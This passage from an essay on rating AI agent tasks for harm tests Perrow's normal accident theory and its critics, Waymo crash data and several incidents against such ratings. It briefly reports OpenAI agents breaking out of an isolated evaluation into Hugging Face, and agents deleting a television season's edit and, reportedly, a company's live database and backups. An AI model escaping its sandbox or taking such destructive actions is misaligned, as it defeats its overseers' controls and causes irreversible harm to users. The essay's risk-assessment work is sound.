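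Perrow's "coupling" means how little slack there is between a system's own parts, which is narrower than coupling to the world. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, lists signs of tight coupling, such as a process that can't wait, steps in a fixed order, and only one way to reach the goal. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is also tightly coupled, but it is simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can usually fill in for an absent teacher. By this standard, an agent that sends 4,000 letters in an afternoon is more tightly coupled than one that sends 100 a day, because nobody has time to stop it.

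*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that Perrow's ratings match accident records poorly. Perrow rated aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. Mining rates fairly low but has always been dangerous. One reason for the mismatch is that the two ratings concern only the likelihood of an accident, not its severity. A bakery and an oil refinery both transform materials, but only the refinery can explode on a large scale.

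Leveson and colleagues also blame the ratings themselves. Perrow placed whole industries on his chart, although engineers can build very different systems within one industry. Air traffic control, for example, is safe partly because its designers loosened the coupling. They divided the airspace into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a controller's mistake.

Perrow admitted that he might have inferred an industry's coupling from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If so, a match between his ratings and the accident record would not show that the ratings predict accidents. Hopkins complains in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the concepts are too vague to settle what the theory covers. Leveson and colleagues, for example, count chemical plants as manufacturing, which Perrow rated low, and treat the plants' many accidents as evidence against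 him. But Perrow's chart lists chemical plants separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems, where the same accidents would support him.

Tests with clearer measures have been rare. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), by Frederick Wolf, notes how few there had been since Perrow's book came out in 1984. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, explains that Wolf treated a refinery as a network of processing units, pipes and connection points, and used their numbers to estimate how many states the plant could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions.

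Wolf's result is the best evidence here that a structural rating can correlate with real harm, because he counted physical features and compared them with actual accidents. It does not yet show that a rating can forecast harm from AI agents. Sammarco notes that the index works only for refineries and that the test covered only a few kinds of disaster. A plant with more pipes also has more places to leak, so such a test has to separate complexity from size. Likewise, an agent that makes 10,000 tool calls has more chances to do harm than one that makes ten, even if each call is equally safe.

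Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found that resource availability was related to how often they had accidental releases (p = 0.01). He suggests that tight coupling may come from budgets as well as from the production process. Similarly, halving the clerk's hours at an invoice company would tighten version A's coupling without changing the agent, its tools or its instructions, and a rating from January would not reflect the change.

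Severe outcomes are even harder to forecast because they also depend on bad luck. After the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. None caused a comparable disaster, because conditions such as the wind or the number of people nearby were different. A rating that correctly marked all 17 as potential disasters would still have been wrong every time if used as a forecast.

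### Driverless cars and an isolated test

Waymo's driverless cars would get some of the highest ratings of any AI system. They act on the physical world without a person approving each turn, and a fatal crash is irreversible. Yet over more than 270 million driverless miles, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a Waymo analysis reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

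A human driver's task has nearly the same ratings as the car's. Its effects are just as direct and irreversible, and the main difference is the autonomy level. So directness and irreversibility can't explain the gap in crashes, and a rater who took high autonomy to mean frequent harm would have wrongly predicted that the car crashes more often than human drivers. The ratings are still right about severity, since one bad decision by the car can kill someone.

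Waymo also shows how safeguards make the ratings harder to test. People have long known that cars can kill, so developers have good reason to test them heavily before removing the driver. Driving also rates low on two other dimensions, because the passenger names an exact destination and a crash is obvious at once. A company that learns of its mistakes the same day can correct them much faster than one that waits for a quarter's payments.

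In the second case, by contrast, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. METR investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). A rater who considered only the intended channels would have seen a closed test environment and given the task a low rating for reach.

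That rating would have relied on the isolation, a safeguard that could itself fail. It seems better to rate such a task twice, once assuming the isolation holds and once assuming it fails. The second rating will often be high, so the rater also needs evidence of how well the isolation has been tested. A test of predictive validity must use the rating made before the incident, even if everyone now agrees that it was wrong.

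### Two incidents rated in hindsight

The deleted Swedish television season and the reported loss of PocketOS's live database show how much a rating can depend on a single assumption. The ratings below use Waghmare and Sufi's classes.

| | Television season | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| What a rater might have assumed | The backup works | The agent can change only the test system |
| Reversibility on that assumption | R1 | R1 |
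| What happened | The agent deleted the finished edit, and the backup had failed | The agent reportedly deleted the live database and its backups |
| Reversibility in hindsight | R3, because the makers could re-edit the raw footage | R3 or R4, depending on what anyone could recover |

Ratings made after an incident are weak evidence that reversibility predicts disasters, because the rater already knows which assumption failed and will focus on it. Before the accident, the rater would have had a long list of assumptions, most of which were true.

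*Accidents, Normal* describes a chemical plant in West Virginia that government inspectors declared very safe shortly before a toxic release. Afterwards they came back and called it an accident waiting to happen. The entry also observes that when investigators find two conditions at the site of an accident, they blame those conditions, but nobody checks the plants that had the same two conditions and no accident. Similarly, nobody has counted the agents that had access to a live server last October and deleted nothing.

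News reports are also biased because the incidents that become public are mostly ones that people couldn't easily undo. If the television company's backup had worked, someone would have restored the season in an hour and there would have been little to report. Nearly all public incidents would therefore get a high reversibility class, even if the class had no value as a forecast. A collection of incidents can't give the rate of harm for any class, but it can suggest questions for raters to ask, such as whether anyone has tried restoring the backup.

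### Which dimensions bear on likelihood and which on severity

The likelihood of harm depends on whether the agent makes a mistake and whether that mistake reaches someone. Severity is how much damage follows. The assignments in the table are tentative because most of the evidence concerns something short of harm.

| Dimension | Bears mainly on | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Likelihood of a wrong action | Ji and colleagues' agents went wrong much more often when the instruction was vague about its target |
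| Directness | Likelihood that a mistake gets through | Studies of how carefully people review agents' actions |
| Action channels | Severity; also likelihood, where outsiders can send the agent instructions | The Hugging Face case, for channels that nobody intended |
| Reversibility | Severity | Reasoning about costs; single incidents |
| Evaluation delay | Severity, through repeated mistakes | Arithmetic only |
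| Autonomy level | Severity after a failure; effect on likelihood unclear | Laboratory experiments, with disputed results for professionals |

Some of the claims about severity hardly need a test, because an optional undo can't make a given mistake more harmful, and a longer delay in noticing it can't reduce how often it is repeated. But tests are needed to find out whether a rater can tell in advance that the undo will work or that the mistake will show up within 30 days.

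The likelihood of harm is harder to test because it also depends on the model, as Li and colleagues' benchmark showed. A test would therefore have to record which model did the work and start again when the company changes the model.

Underspecification has the best support as a predictor, because several researchers changed only the instructions and saw the agents' behaviour change. But those researchers wrote the vague instructions themselves and ran them in test environments. Nobody has shown that a manager's count of the open decisions in an ordinary instruction predicts anything.

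The six ratings may also forecast harm no better than a much simpler measure, such as the number of messages and transactions each task sends outside the company per day. The company could find out by recording both in January and comparing them with the harm that occurs during the year. If the simple count ranks the harmful tasks just as well, the ratings may still help the company choose safeguards, but they will not have improved the forecast.
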